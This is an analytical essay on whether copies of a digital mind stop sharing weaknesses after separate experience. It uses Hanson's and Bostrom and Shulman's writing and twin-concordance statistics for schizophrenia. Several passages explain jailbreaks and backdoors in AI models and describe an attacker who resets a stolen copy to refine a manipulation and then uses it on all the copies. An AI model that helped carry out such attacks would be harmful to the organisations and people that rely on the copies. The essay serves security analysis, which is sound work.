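# Whether separate experience after copying makes digital minds meaningfully different

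## What it means for copies of a mind to become different

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. Anyone who has its complete stored state can start copies of it on other machines, and each copy will begin with the same memories, habits and skills. Philosophers and economists have written about such copying since at least the 1990s. They have mostly asked who the copies are, what anyone owes them, and how large numbers of them would affect wages. They have only occasionally asked the more practical question of whether copies that have spent some time apart still have the same weaknesses.

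Suppose a company makes a thousand copies of a digital mind at once and gives them different jobs. One handles insurance claims, another schedules railway repairs, and another answers hospital patients' questions. Over the next year, each copy meets different people and makes different mistakes. A caller then talks to the claims copy for an afternoon and persuades it to hand over forty strangers' medical files. Should the company expect the other 999 copies to give in to the same caller?

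On the morning of the copying, the answer would have been close to yes. Two copies that start from the same state and receive the same input go through the same steps, apart from hardware errors and any randomness in the program. After a year of *divergence* (the buildup of differences between copies after copying), that argument no longer works. The company would need to know how much of the claims copy's gullibility was present on the first morning and how much came from its year in Lyon.

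### Emulations and trained systems

The term "digital mind" covers two quite different things. One is the brain emulation, a working computer model of a particular person's brain. Nobody has made one yet, but in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson described how one might be made. Researchers would learn how small units such as synapses respond to their inputs, take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the model on a computer. They would need very little understanding of how the brain works at any larger scale, much as a programmer can move old software to a new machine without knowing why it works.

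The other kind is the trained AI system, such as the language models behind chat assistants. Developers train a neural network on a vast quantity of text, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs are useful. These numbers, called *weights*, determine how the network responds to any input. Copying is routine, since a company that runs a popular assistant runs the same weights on many machines at once. Whether any of these systems has a mind in the full sense is disputed. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that it is not obvious whether present systems are to some degree conscious. We can consider the question about the caller without settling this, because a system can fall for a trick whether or not it feels anything.

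*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the fullest picture of a society of copies. It assumes that emulations, or "ems", become cheap, and uses standard economics and other social science to work out what follows. All the copies of one original human make up a clan, and about a thousand highly productive clans earn most of the wages. "Spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that an em makes at the start of a workday and that retire or end by its close. Many spur tasks take about an hour of the spur's own time. Ems in this world think of a spur's end as a part of their own life that they chose not to remember, rather than as a death.

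Hanson writes that a new copy has exactly the memories and mental habits of the em it came from, but its experiences diverge from then on. Teams copied together soon form their own cultures. He leaves open whether copies lose the sense of being the same person gradually or in jumps. In a passage from his book, quoted in a critical review on Econlib, he says that ems who make a plan together and then split up to carry it out will probably feel like one person, while copies who openly disagree will see themselves more as different people. Clans might therefore discourage open disagreement and emphasize their members' shared mental style and early memories over recent memories and opinions, which often differ.

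That passage divides a mind into a part that stays the same and a part that changes, and it matters a great deal which part a manipulator targets. Hanson is writing there about identity and loyalty, however, and his forecast rests on assumptions that not everyone accepts. The critic on Econlib thinks ems would be "robot-like", devoted to their human owners and with little personality, in which case they would disagree less with each other to begin with.

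### How a year of work gets into a copy

"Experience" covers several mechanisms, and they reach to different depths.

The shallowest difference is in *context*, the text and other input available to a model as it works, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents it has opened. A model with weights θ and context c assigns each possible answer y a probability p(y | c, θ). Reading c does not change θ. Two copies in different conversations are therefore the same mathematical function evaluated at two different inputs, and once the software clears a conversation, the model retains nothing from it.

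Stored memories last longer. The software around the model saves notes from its work and puts the relevant ones back into the context on later days. After a year, a copy may have thousands of these notes, but they still arrive as text within c, and θ does not change. Even so, a single note that callers from "head office" are sometimes impostors could determine what the claims copy does next.

Light changes to the weights go a step deeper. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually for a narrower purpose. Developers might take a few thousand well-handled insurance letters and nudge the weights so that answers of that kind become more probable. The copy now runs on θ + δ, where δ is typically a small change, and it carries its new habits even when the context is empty. The model that developers start from is the *base model*. (Many engineers keep that term for a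 model with no chat or safety training yet. When the topic is copies, it is more useful to let it cover any model from which someone makes fine-tuned versions.)

The deepest change comes from long continued learning, in which training goes on for as long as the copy works and draws on everything it meets. δ can then keep growing, and could in principle overwrite dispositions that the base model had. Human brains do something like this all the time, and a faithful emulation would too. Brains have no clear line between weights and context, because a conversation leaves traces in the connections and some of those traces last for life.

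A year apart could therefore change copies very little or quite a lot. An AI copy that only keeps notes would end the year with the same weights it started with, while an emulation would have been changing throughout. Even for emulations, Hanson gives reasons not to expect too much change in one year. He expects most ems to be near their peak productivity, at a subjective age of 50 or more, and he thinks that minds become less flexible as experience fits them to particular surroundings. If a fifty-year-old em splits into copies, then a year later each copy still shares fifty of its fifty-one years with the others, including childhood, and a spur that lasts only an hour hardly diverges at all.

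### Three senses of "different"

The claim that copies of a mind have become different can mean three things that are easily confused: that the copies are now separate persons, that they know and do different things, or that they fail in different ways.

Suppose someone copies A, and B and C both wake up with A's memories. B and C cannot both be identical with A, because they would then be identical with each other, and they are in different places. The British philosopher Derek Parfit held that "Relation R", rather than identity, is what matters in survival. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) quotes his definition of it as psychological connectedness (direct psychological links) and/or psychological continuity (overlapping chains of strong connectedness), with the right kind of cause. A can stand in that relation to both B and C. Philosophers remain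 split on similar cases. Shulman cites a 2009 survey about a teletransporter that destroys a body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that the traveller dies. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. The company with the thousand copies can leave it open too, because even people who are clearly distinct can fall for the same fraud.

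Differences in knowledge and behaviour are the easiest to observe. The claims copy knows French insurance law and the railway copy knows axle bearings, and they would write different letters about the same complaint. Such differences may be large and permanent. *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argues that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all the adaptations. The single copy with the best average across tasks may be much worse at each task than the copy that specialises in it.

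A vulnerability is a disposition to fail when the right input comes along. Copies differ in this sense when one copy's failure no longer predicts another's. (Twin researchers have a number for something very similar, called concordance: the chance that one twin has a condition, given that the other has it.)

Copies can differ in the first two senses while their vulnerabilities stay the same. Suppose the original was a woman who, as a young clerk, adored her first supervisor and never learned to refuse her anything. All thousand emulations of her have that memory and the same deference. A year later, the claims copy and the railway copy have different friends and skills, argue about politics, and would each be offended to be told she is not her own person. But both still defer to the supervisor, so a caller who can imitate the supervisor's voice can get either copy to hand over files.

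Copies that have barely diverged can also stop sharing a weakness. Suppose two copies are alike in almost everything an hour after copying, and one is told that a fraudster is imitating the supervisor. Only the other would now be unprepared for the fraudster's call. The amount of divergence is therefore a poor guide to whether both copies still have a weakness. That depends on whether the divergence affected the disposition that the attack relies on.

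For trained AI systems, the two standard examples of such a weakness are jailbreaks and backdoors. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model do what its safety training taught it to refuse, such as a request for a poison recipe hidden in a bedtime story. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only with a particular trigger, perhaps an odd phrase or a certain date. Separate experience seems likelier to help against jailbreaks than against backdoors. A copy that deals with the public will encounter attempts at manipulation and may learn from them, if it has some way of learning. It will hardly ever meet the backdoor's trigger by accident, so its ordinary work gives it nothing to learn from.

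### Judgement of one's own, or more content on the same dispositions

One might expect a separate life to give each copy its own judgement and defences, roughly as people say growing up does. Someone cheated by one builder checks the next builder's invoices, and copies in a thousand workplaces would meet different dishonest people. Shulman notes that an employer might fear copies will change their values in response to differing experiences. In his scenario, the copies agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state. This precaution makes sense only if experience can change values. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that when the parts of a large system adapt separately to local circumstances, their values may drift separately too, and that finding and removing the drift could be expensive.

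Hanson's book describes a situation closer to the case of the caller. Clans could coach their members through a voice in the head, using statistics on how similar copies fared, but the cultures that teams develop may make this coaching less useful. If a sibling copy's history is no longer a good guide, its failures are probably less useful as warnings too. This is only a hint, since career advice could stop applying long before the copies stop sharing a weakness for flattery.

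The opposite expectation is that separate experience adds content to a mind but doesn't change the dispositions that manipulators exploit. Bostrom and Shulman come nearest to stating it. They propose that someone with exact copies of a digital mind could experiment on them to find its weaknesses, refine an attack, and then use it on "an entire copy clan". An attacker could save the state of one copy, try an approach, and restore the saved state if it failed, so that the copy wouldn't remember the attempt. A human con artist gets one or two tries before the victim grows wary, but this attacker could make ten thousand. Once an approach worked, he could use it on all the other copies. He might obtain the first copy by theft, which Hanson expects most ems to fear, though for other reasons (torture, slavery, exposed secrets).

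Bostrom and Shulman state the idea in one line and do not defend it. As worded, it is most likely to hold for copies that are still exact. If the members of a clan have lived apart for a year, the attack can work on the clan only if most of them still have the weakness.

If each of the thousand copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in to a certain approach, and their failures are independent, the company should expect about one failure when the caller tries all of them. The chance that every copy fails is 1 in 10 to the power 3000. If the copies share the weakness completely, there is a 999 in 1000 chance that none fails and a 1 in 1000 chance that all do. The average is one failure in both cases. Bostrom and Shulman describe this sort of risk when they write that cyberattacks may favour one-to-many assaults on shared vulnerabilities, and that rare, very large events could account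 for much of the expected damage. Hanson is less worried about security. The critic on Econlib cites his remark that well-designed computers can be safe from theft, assault and disease, and asks why computer viruses would not plague ems as germs plague humans. Hanson does predict, in another post on Overcoming Bias, that em firms and cities will avoid relying too heavily on any one clan, but his reasons are nepotism and a poor match of skills to jobs. A shared weakness would be another reason, and arguably a better one.

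There are also reasons to think the exploitable dispositions are deep-seated. Ems get their desires from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", as Hanson put it to Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, and they keep those desires even where they no longer serve any function. A year of scheduling railway repairs would not obviously remove the wish to be liked. In 1994 Hanson already expected a large family of copies to have less diversity of thought, enough to put it at a disadvantage in creative trades. In *Help Me Imagine*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he asks readers to picture a close-knit community that someone copied a hundred times five years ago. The hundred communities could ignore one another, or they could deliberately keep in step, down to the films they watch and the dinners they eat. He suggests that if they kept tightly in step and a few copies of you ran away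 from home, all the copies of your spouse might worry that their partners would soon do the same. The spouses would be inferring from one copy's failure to another's, but Hanson ties this worry to copies that work at staying alike, and he stipulates that their circumstances differ only slightly. The company's copies do not work at staying alike, and their circumstances differ more than slightly.

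*What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a speculative essay about biological clones, predicts that members of a clan would disagree considerably over politics, because genes influence political values less strongly. It also predicts that they would know one another's likely failure modes in advance, and that even those who deviated would do so in fairly predictable ways. In one example, a clan prone to coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, would cook without gluten, and a member who moved away might not learn of the problem until he fell ill years later. The clan's habits protect him while he stays, but he remains susceptible. Similarly, a copy whose notes warn it about a known trick may be safe only as long as the right note is in its context.

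Much of the disagreement depends on whether dispositions can be separated from the rest of a mind. Hanson reads Shulman as picturing a mind's values as a small, static file that a large system can store cheaply and leave unchanged while skills and memories accumulate elsewhere. He doubts that large minds can be divided so neatly (Overcoming Bias). If susceptibilities are like Shulman's file, a year of claims work won't change them. If they can't be separated from the rest of the mind, each job will shift them a little, and in a different direction for each copy. A copy that spends its year among honest people may become easier to fool. The shift may also be too small to matter against an attack that someone has tuned over ten thousand tries.

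None of these writers had a copied mind to test. The blog Cold Takes points out that we could learn more about the effects of choices and environments by comparing copies of one person than we usually can from social science today. Until someone can run that comparison, the evidence has to come from people, animals and AI models that began alike and then diverged.

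## How to measure whether copies share a weakness

We can compare twins, animals and AI models on the same scale by using *concordance*, a measure from twin research. For copies, it is the chance that one copy fails, given that another copy of the same original has failed. If the concordance for giving in to the caller is 0.4 and the claims copy has given in, the company should estimate a 40% chance that the railway copy will give in if he calls it too.

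Concordance means little without the *base rate*, the chance that a randomly chosen mind has the same failure. Almost everyone catches a cold each year, so concordance for colds is very high in identical twins and also in pairs of strangers. If concordance equals the base rate, one copy's failure doesn't help predict the other's. Dividing concordance by the base rate gives how many times higher the risk is for someone with an affected twin, as *On the Origin of Rheumatoid Arthritis* explains for that disease.

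For twins, the base rate comes from the general population. A base rate is harder to get for copies, because a thousand copies of one woman all come from the same person. If 300 of them give in to the caller, the company can't tell whether she is unusually likely to give in or whether 30% of all minds would have done the same. To find out, it would have to let the same caller try digital minds made from other people, in similar jobs.

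### Counting people instead of pairs

There are two ways to compute concordance from the same twins, and they give different answers. Allen, in *Models of Proband Concordance Rates for Twins in a Clinical Series* (1970), works through an invented population of 15,000 pairs of identical twins in which 1% of the individuals, or 300 people, have some disease. In 100 pairs both twins are ill, and in another 100 pairs only one is. (If the twins in a pair fell ill independently, we would expect only one or two pairs with both ill, since 15,000 × 0.01² = 1.5.)

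The *pairwise* rate is the share of affected pairs in which both twins are ill, here 100 out of 200, or 50%. The *probandwise* rate is the share of probands (ill people through whom their families enter a study) whose twin is also ill. Here 200 of the 300 ill people have an ill twin, so the rate is 67%. If both twins are ill in B pairs and only one is ill in O pairs, the pairwise rate is B/(B + O) and the probandwise rate is 2B/(2B + O).

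The company wants to know how likely one copy is to fail, given that another has failed. The probandwise rate gives this probability. *Concordance Rates of Birth Defects After Assisted Reproductive Technology* notes that only the probandwise rate can be compared directly with the base rate, which also counts individuals.

Allen prefers it mainly because of incomplete records. Suppose Hospital X sees a random half of all ill people, Hospital Y sees a random fifth, and the doctors at both find out whether each patient's twin is also ill. Pairs with two ill twins will be overrepresented in both hospitals' records, because they have two chances of turning up at a hospital instead of one.

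| Source of the count | Pairs, both ill | Pairs, one ill | Pairwise rate | Ill people seen | Of these, with an ill twin | Probandwise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 100 | 100 | 50% | 300 | 200 | 67% |
| Hospital X | 75 | 50 | 60% | 150 | 100 | 67% |
| Hospital Y | 36 | 20 | 64% | 60 | 40 | 67% |

The two doctors disagree about the pairwise rate but agree about the probandwise rate. Like the hospitals, a company that hears about only some of its copies' failures can still estimate concordance if it checks the other copy each time it learns of a failure. But Allen adds that neither rate is reliable if ill people from concordant pairs are more likely to reach a hospital. Something similar could easily happen with copies, since two copies that hand over the same files probably attract more attention than one.

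The choice of rate has affected researchers' conclusions. A review of eight twin studies of schizophrenia in the early 1990s found a pairwise rate of 28.4% and a probandwise rate of 40.2% for identical twins, according to Imamura, Morimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental factors of schizophrenia and autism spectrum disorder*. The reviewer, Torrey, used the pairwise rate and concluded that concordance was weaker than his colleagues believed. *When assessing twin concordance, use the probandwise not the pairwise rate* (1992) attributed that conclusion to his choice of rate. From here on, concordance means the probandwise rate.

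### A mostly shared susceptibility behind a mostly unshared failure

When a failure is rare, two copies can share much more than half of their weakness even if their concordance is only 40%.

The geneticist D. S. Falconer faced this difficulty with inherited diseases. In *The inheritance of liability to certain diseases* (Falconer, 1965), he pointed out that a higher incidence among patients' relatives shows that heredity plays some part, but that the size of the increase has no simple interpretation. He therefore assumed that a continuous *liability* underlies the yes-or-no outcome. This liability-threshold model applies to copies as follows.

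We can give each mind a number x for its susceptibility to a certain failure. Many small influences add up to x, so we can reasonably assume that it follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), which we scale to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A mind fails if x exceeds a threshold t, which is determined by the base rate K, the share of minds that fail. If K is 1%, t is 2.33, because 1% of the distribution lies above that point, and if K is 50%, t is 0.

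Now take two copies with liabilities x₁ and x₂ and a correlation r between them. One can picture each liability as the sum of a part that the copies have in common and a part that each has to itself:

x₁ = √r · s + √(1 − r) · e₁

x₂ = √r · s + √(1 − r) · e₂

Here s, e₁ and e₂ are independent normal variables. For copies, s would consist mainly of dispositions already present on the morning of the copying, and e₁ and e₂ of whatever the year added. Concordance is the probability that both copies are over the threshold, divided by the probability that one of them is:

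C = P(x₁ > t and x₂ > t) / K

Suppose r is 0.8, so the two copies share four fifths of the variation in liability. With a base rate of 1%, the probability that both copies exceed the threshold is about 0.0038. Dividing by 0.01 gives a concordance of 0.38. Smith (1970), in *Heritability of liability and concordance in monozygous twins*, got about 37% for the same case by splitting the population into 40 genetic classes and adding up the results by computer. For r = 0.5, he got about 13%.

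At a base rate of 50%, the probability that both copies fail is exactly 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). For r = 0.8 this is 0.398, and dividing by 0.5 gives a concordance of 0.80. The concordance has doubled even though the copies are exactly as alike in their susceptibility as before.

This happens because when a failure is rare, a copy that fails is usually only just over the threshold. With a threshold of 2.33, the copies that fail have an average liability of about 2.67. The other copy's liability averages 0.8 times that, or 2.13, which is slightly below the threshold, so it probably gets through the year without an incident. But a mind with a liability of 2.13 is still more susceptible than about 98% of all minds, and a little more pressure might make it fail. With the threshold at 0, the copies that fail have an average liability of 0.80, and the other copy's average is 0.64, well above the threshold.

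So if the claims copy hands over the files and the railway copy turns the same caller away, the company can't conclude that the copies have grown apart in this respect, even if sixty pairs in a hundred differ like this.

Dividing concordance by the base rate doesn't solve the problem. In the example with r = 0.8, one copy's failure makes the other's 38 times as likely when the base rate is 1%, but only 1.6 times as likely when it is 50%. To compare a rare failure with a common one, researchers work backward from the observed table of pairs to the r that would have produced it. This r is called the tetrachoric correlation, and *Shared etiology of type 1 diabetes and Hashimoto's thyroiditis* describes the procedure. For Allen's invented twins, with a concordance of 67% at a base rate of 1%, r would be about 0.95.

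Smith gives an example of researchers making this mistake. Family data on clubfoot had suggested a heritability of liability of 0.60 to 0.68. (Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that goes with genetic differences. If nothing in the environment makes twins alike, it equals r for identical twins.) One of the researchers cited as an anomaly an older set of 40 identical pairs with a concordance of only 33%. But clubfoot affects only about 0.12% of the population. Smith calculated that at that base rate, a concordance of 33% implies a heritability of about 0.83, so the twins were, if anything, more alike than the family data suggested.

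The liabilities in these examples are hypothetical and unobserved, but genetic data now allow a partial check. If the model is right, pairs in which both twins have a disease should on average carry more inherited risk than pairs in which only one does. Dang, Oliver and colleagues (2025), in *Epilepsy concordance in monozygotic twins*, tested this on 102 identical pairs, after excluding pairs in which a brain injury or a known rare mutation explained the illness. They computed a polygenic risk score, which adds up the small effects of many common genetic variants, and measured it in standard deviations from the average of 14,632 other Australians. The 49 pairs in which both twins had epilepsy averaged 0.71, and the 53 pairs in which only one did averaged 0.18. The difference was statistically significant, but not when they split the small sample by type of epilepsy. Under the model, the second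 group should also score somewhat above the general population. It did, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

One difficulty in applying the model to copies is that r reflects everything two copies have in common, including what they acquired after copying. If the company gives all its copies the same instructions and the same faulty caller-identification software, they will fail together for reasons that have nothing to do with the woman they came from. Smith makes the same point about twins, in whom high concordance may indicate very high heritability or a common environment. Twin researchers separate the two by comparing identical with fraternal twins. The company could similarly compare copies with minds of other origins that work under the same instructions.

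The other difficulty is that the method assumes a bell curve. Smith defends this assumption as robust in practice, and he treats the sharp threshold as a convenience that can be replaced with a smoothly rising risk. But he also reports that Morton and colleagues compared the bell-curve model with their own, which has rare genes of large effect, and that theirs more often fit several sets of family data well. Gullibility plausibly has many small causes. A backdoor is more like a rare gene of large effect, since someone put it there and a copy either has it or doesn't. For a backdoor, it makes more sense to measure directly what share of the copies still have it.

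### How many independent minds a thousand copies are worth

Most of the company's decisions concern all thousand copies. For example, it might want to know how many failures to budget for in a bad year, or whether to pay for a second opinion from another copy.

For this, one needs the correlation between outcomes, ρ, as distinct from the correlation between liabilities, r. Score each copy 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that both copies in a pair fail is KC, so the covariance of their scores is KC − K². Each score has a variance of K(1 − K). Dividing one by the other gives

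ρ = (C − K) / (1 − K)

which is 0 when concordance equals the base rate and 1 when the copies always fail together. It is the same quantity as the observed-scale heritability in Wray, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling*. They remark that researchers seldom report it because it changes with the prevalence of the disease. The two examples with r = 0.8 illustrate this, since ρ is 0.37 at a base rate of 1% and 0.59 at 50%. For describing the copies' dispositions that is a defect. The company's budget depends on actual failures, so for that purpose ρ is the right number.

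Statisticians who run trials on groups have long had to deal with such correlations. Thirty students from one seminar group tell them less about a teaching method than thirty students from thirty groups, because the thirty had the same teacher. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, the design effect 1 + ρ(m − 1) for groups of size m, by which one multiplies the number of students needed. One can also divide by it. N copies with an outcome correlation of ρ then count as

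N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent minds. As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

With a base rate of 1% and a concordance of 33%, the figure that Imamura and colleagues cite for schizophrenia in Danish identical twins, ρ is 0.32/0.99, or about 0.32. Two copies then count as 1.5 independent minds, ten as 2.6, a hundred as 3.0, and either a thousand or a million as about 3.1.

ρ describes how widely the share of failing copies varies. The company should expect 10 failures among 1,000 copies whatever ρ is. If the copies are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, so a year with 20 failures would be surprising. If ρ is 0.32, the standard deviation is about 57, and the company should prepare for long quiet periods and an occasional year with a hundred or more failures.

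The same arithmetic applies when copies check one another's work. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that sources with correlated errors give as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If a thousand copies each estimate the value of a flooded warehouse and their errors have a correlation of 0.32, averaging their estimates is about as good as averaging those of three independent assessors.

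The formula assumes that every pair of copies has the same correlation, but real clans would probably be less uniform. Copies that split last week should resemble each other more than copies that split ten years ago, and those in the same office will have heard the same warnings. One can use the average correlation over all pairs instead, but it will hide any small group whose members nearly always fail together.

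Concordance describes pairs of copies, so it doesn't determine how likely all thousand are to fail together. It would therefore also be a mistake to treat them as three minds and put the chance of total failure at 0.01³, or one in a million. For example, two clans of a thousand could both have a base rate of 1% and a concordance of 33%. In one clan, the copies all do the same thing on 32% of occasions, whether failing or holding out, and each acts independently the rest of the time. They all fail together on about 1 occasion in 310. In the other clan, liabilities follow the threshold model with an r of about 0.76, and all the copies fail together on about 1 occasion in 200,000. Researchers could not tell these clans apart by studying pairs, however many they included, and would have to look at larger groups.

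### Failures that an attacker chooses

Twins mostly encounter the causes of disease by chance. Copies may face someone who deliberately searches for what exploits a weakness in one copy and then tries it on another, so the numbers have to be interpreted differently for copies than for twins.

Concordance measured on ordinary failures can make a clan look safer than it is. A base rate of 1% in ordinary work is an average over the situations that copies happen to meet, and most of these are harmless. An attacker with a stolen copy that he can reset after every attempt, as Bostrom and Shulman imagine, can look for the few inputs on which it nearly always fails. In the threshold model, refining an approach lowers t for any mind that receives it. If he turns an approach that works on 1% of minds into one that works on half of them, and r stays at 0.8, the concordance rises from 0.38 to 0.80, although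 the copies have become no more alike.

Backdoors are the extreme case because copies hardly ever encounter the trigger in ordinary work, so the company has no pairs of failures to count. But if someone who knows the trigger uses it, the failure rate may be close to 100% in every copy that has kept the backdoor.

For attacks, the more useful figure is the rate of *transfer*, which is the share of attacks successful on one model that also work on another. This is a form of concordance, with attacks in place of families, so it needs a base rate for comparison. A convincing imitation of a bank manager, for example, might fool many minds whatever their origin. If a quarter of the attacks tuned on the claims copy also work on the railway copy, that points to a common weakness only if fewer than a quarter work on minds with a different origin.

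To the attacker it makes no difference where the weakness comes from. With a transfer rate of 0.25, a single attack that he sends to the other 999 copies should succeed on about 250 of them. If he wants one particular copy, he can prepare several attacks. The chance that all of ten attacks fail is 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06, so he has about a 94% chance that at least one works. (The 0.25 is a round number for the sake of the arithmetic, though researchers have measured transfer rates between real models.)

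The 94% holds only if the ten attacks succeed or fail independently of one another, which is doubtful because he developed all ten on the same copy and they may be variations on one trick, such as imitating the supervisor whom the original adored. If the railway copy has a note warning it about that trick, all ten could fail. Suppose that half of the copies are immune to all ten attacks, and that each attack has an independent 50% chance of working on any copy in the other half. The transfer rate is still 0.25, but his chance of getting into a given copy with ten attacks is now just under 50%. If instead a quarter of the copies fall for all ten attacks and the rest for none, his chance is 25%, the same as with a single attack. A target that remembers the earlier attempts may also grow more suspicious with each one.

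But he can choose attacks that differ from one another, which would bring him closer to 94%. He may also be able to steal a second copy. An attack tuned on a single copy may depend on something that only that copy picked up during its year, in which case it won't transfer. An attack that works on two copies with different histories is more likely to depend on something both had when they were copied, and most of the other 998 probably still have it.

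## Schizophrenia and other mental illness in identical twins

Identical twins are the nearest thing to copied people. They come from one fertilised egg that splits in two, so they have almost the same genes but live separate lives. The split happens long before either twin has any memories, so it copies a genome rather than a mind. Researchers have been counting illnesses in twins since the 1920s, paying particular attention to schizophrenia.

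Schizophrenia is a long-lasting illness whose symptoms include delusions, hallucinations, social withdrawal and disorganised thought. It affects about 0.4% to 1% of people (Kanwal, Pardo and Naz, 2026, *Genetic Variants from Large Cohorts and Familial Studies Implicate Common Mechanisms*). New cases peak at around age 22, by which time twins have had many years to become different from each other.

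### One in three

The best recent figures come from Denmark, which keeps national registers of twins and of psychiatric patients. *Heritability of Schizophrenia and Schizophrenia Spectrum* (2018) linked the two registers to study 31,524 twin pairs born between 1951 and 2000, with follow-up until June 2011. Concordance for schizophrenia was 33% in identical twins and 7% in fraternal twins. Estimated heritability was 79% for schizophrenia and 73% for the schizophrenia spectrum, which also includes related psychotic and personality disorders.

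Few twins have schizophrenia, even in a whole country. *Is an Early Age at Illness Onset in Schizophrenia Associated With Increased Genetic Susceptibility?* (Hilker, Helenius and colleagues, 2017) gives the raw counts for the same cohort. At least one twin had the illness in 81 identical pairs and 367 fraternal pairs, and both twins had it in 12 pairs of each type. Of the 93 identical twins who were ill, 24 (26%) had an ill twin, compared with 24 of the 379 ill fraternal twins (6%).

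The published 33% is higher than 26% because it accounts for the many twins who were still young when follow-up ended. Those born in 2000 were only about eleven, so a pair that looked discordant (only one twin ill) might have become concordant later. The 2018 study corrected for this by giving extra weight to twins with complete follow-up, to represent similar twins without it. Such a correction could introduce errors, but Neurotorium, a teaching site on brain science, reports that the results were almost identical when the researchers used only pairs born by 1981, whom they could follow for at least 30 years.

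The small number of concordant pairs is harder to correct for. With 12 such pairs out of 81, the uncorrected rate of 26% is compatible with anything from about 16% to 39%. Hilker and colleagues also note that once one twin has a diagnosis, doctors may be more likely to notice the other's symptoms, which would raise concordance. But the registers miss people who never saw a psychiatrist, which could lower it.

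Among identical and fraternal pairs combined, the second twin's risk was 4.7 times as high if the first twin fell ill before age 22. Among identical pairs, 10 of 46 second twins fell ill when the first twin's illness began before 30, but only 1 of 34 did when it began at 30 or later. Part of this gap arises because a later onset in the first twin leaves less time for the second to fall ill before follow-up ends. Hilker and colleagues interpret early illness as a sign of stronger genetic susceptibility. If copies follow the same pattern, the company should worry more about the other copies when one fails in its first week than when one fails after ten difficult years.

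### Why older studies found higher concordance

Older studies usually found that twins shared schizophrenia more often. *Detection of Morphological Abnormalities in Schizophrenia* (Priol, Denis and colleagues, 2021) cites a review by Cardno and Gottesman that gave a range of 41% to 65% for identical twins and 0% to 28% for fraternal twins. In 1946 the psychiatrist Franz Kallmann reported the best-known figure, 86% for identical twins in New York State.

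The Norwegian psychiatrist Einar Kringlen, who had spent much of his career on this problem, explains in *Twin research in Norway with special emphasis on psychiatric studies* (2016) why Kallmann's figure was so high. Kallmann found his twins through the staff of mental hospitals. The staff might not know that a patient was a twin if the other twin was healthy and lived elsewhere, so discordant pairs tended to be missed. American psychiatrists also used a very broad definition of schizophrenia at the time. They might call a pair concordant when one twin had typical schizophrenia and the other had a borderline condition, while Scandinavian psychiatrists would probably have called the same pair discordant.

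Kallmann's uncorrected rate was 69%. He then raised it to account for healthy twins who were still young enough to fall ill. The standard adjustment assumes that these twins face the ordinary risk for the rest of the risk period, roughly ages 15 to 45. But when both twins fall ill, they usually do so within a short time of each other, so a twin who has stayed well for years after the other's illness is at lower risk than the adjustment assumes. All three of these errors raised the figure.

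The choice between pairwise and probandwise concordance also affects the reported rate, as in Torrey's review, so a lower rate in a later decade doesn't by itself show that twins have become less alike.

Kringlen avoided Kallmann's sampling problem by starting from birth records. He checked about 25,600 Norwegian twin pairs born between 1901 and 1930 against a national register of psychosis and found 55 identical and 90 fraternal pairs in which at least one twin had schizophrenia. Concordance was 25% in identical pairs and 4% in fraternal pairs based on hospital records, and 38% and 10% based on his own examinations of the twins. *Schizophrenia in the National Academy of Sciences-National Research Council Twin Registry* reported similar rates for an American registry, 30.9% and 6.5%, although correcting for how the registry had selected its twins brought the rates closer to those of earlier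 studies.

In *Concordance of positive, negative and disorganised psychotic syndromes in five twin samples*, Cardno, Marshall and colleagues (2026) examined whether twin concordance depends on which symptoms are counted. They reanalysed case records from three classic schizophrenia samples, including Kringlen's, and two London samples of people with psychosis, looking for particular combinations of symptoms instead of relying on diagnoses. For delusions together with hallucinations, concordance was 37.7% to 41.4% in identical twins and 6.0% to 6.3% in fraternal twins. Heritability was 81% (95% confidence interval 58% to 88%) in the one sample that allowed an estimate.

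The study reassesses twins from earlier research (in four of the five samples, the birth years run from 1878 to 1986), so it doesn't add a population independent of Kringlen's. It does show that concordance stays between about a third and two fifths when researchers apply one modern checklist to everyone.

### How much susceptibility the twins have in common

Identical twins can differ in whether they develop schizophrenia without separate lives having made them very different. At a concordance of 33%, two thirds of the identical twins of people with schizophrenia do not develop the illness. Under the threshold model, with a base rate of 1%, that concordance still implies a correlation of about 0.76 between identical twins' liabilities. A concordance of 7% in fraternal twins implies a correlation of about 0.35.

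Under the same model, the healthy twins in discordant identical pairs have an average liability, or susceptibility, about 1.65 standard deviations above the population mean, higher than that of roughly 95% of people.

Identical twins share nearly all of the genes that differ between people, and fraternal twins share half of them on average, so doubling the gap between the two correlations gives a rough estimate of heritability. The result is 82%, close to the 79% from the Danish study's fuller model. The correlation for fraternal twins is slightly under half that for identical twins. It would be well over half if growing up in the same home were an important cause of schizophrenia. Cardno and colleagues likewise estimated that the shared environment contributed nothing.

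This calculation assumes that identical and fraternal twins share their environments to the same extent. Critics doubt this, because people may treat identical twins more alike. If similar treatment makes both twins ill, the calculation overestimates the effect of genes. Priol and colleagues similarly object that many identical twins share a placenta, while fraternal twins each have their own, so trouble during pregnancy may affect both twins more often in identical pairs.

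Some evidence suggests that twin studies overstate heritability. Cardno and colleagues note that heritability estimates for psychotic disorders are about 80% in twin studies but about 60% in studies of other relatives and of adopted children. One possible reason is that identical twins, unlike ordinary siblings, share new mutations that arose before the egg split.

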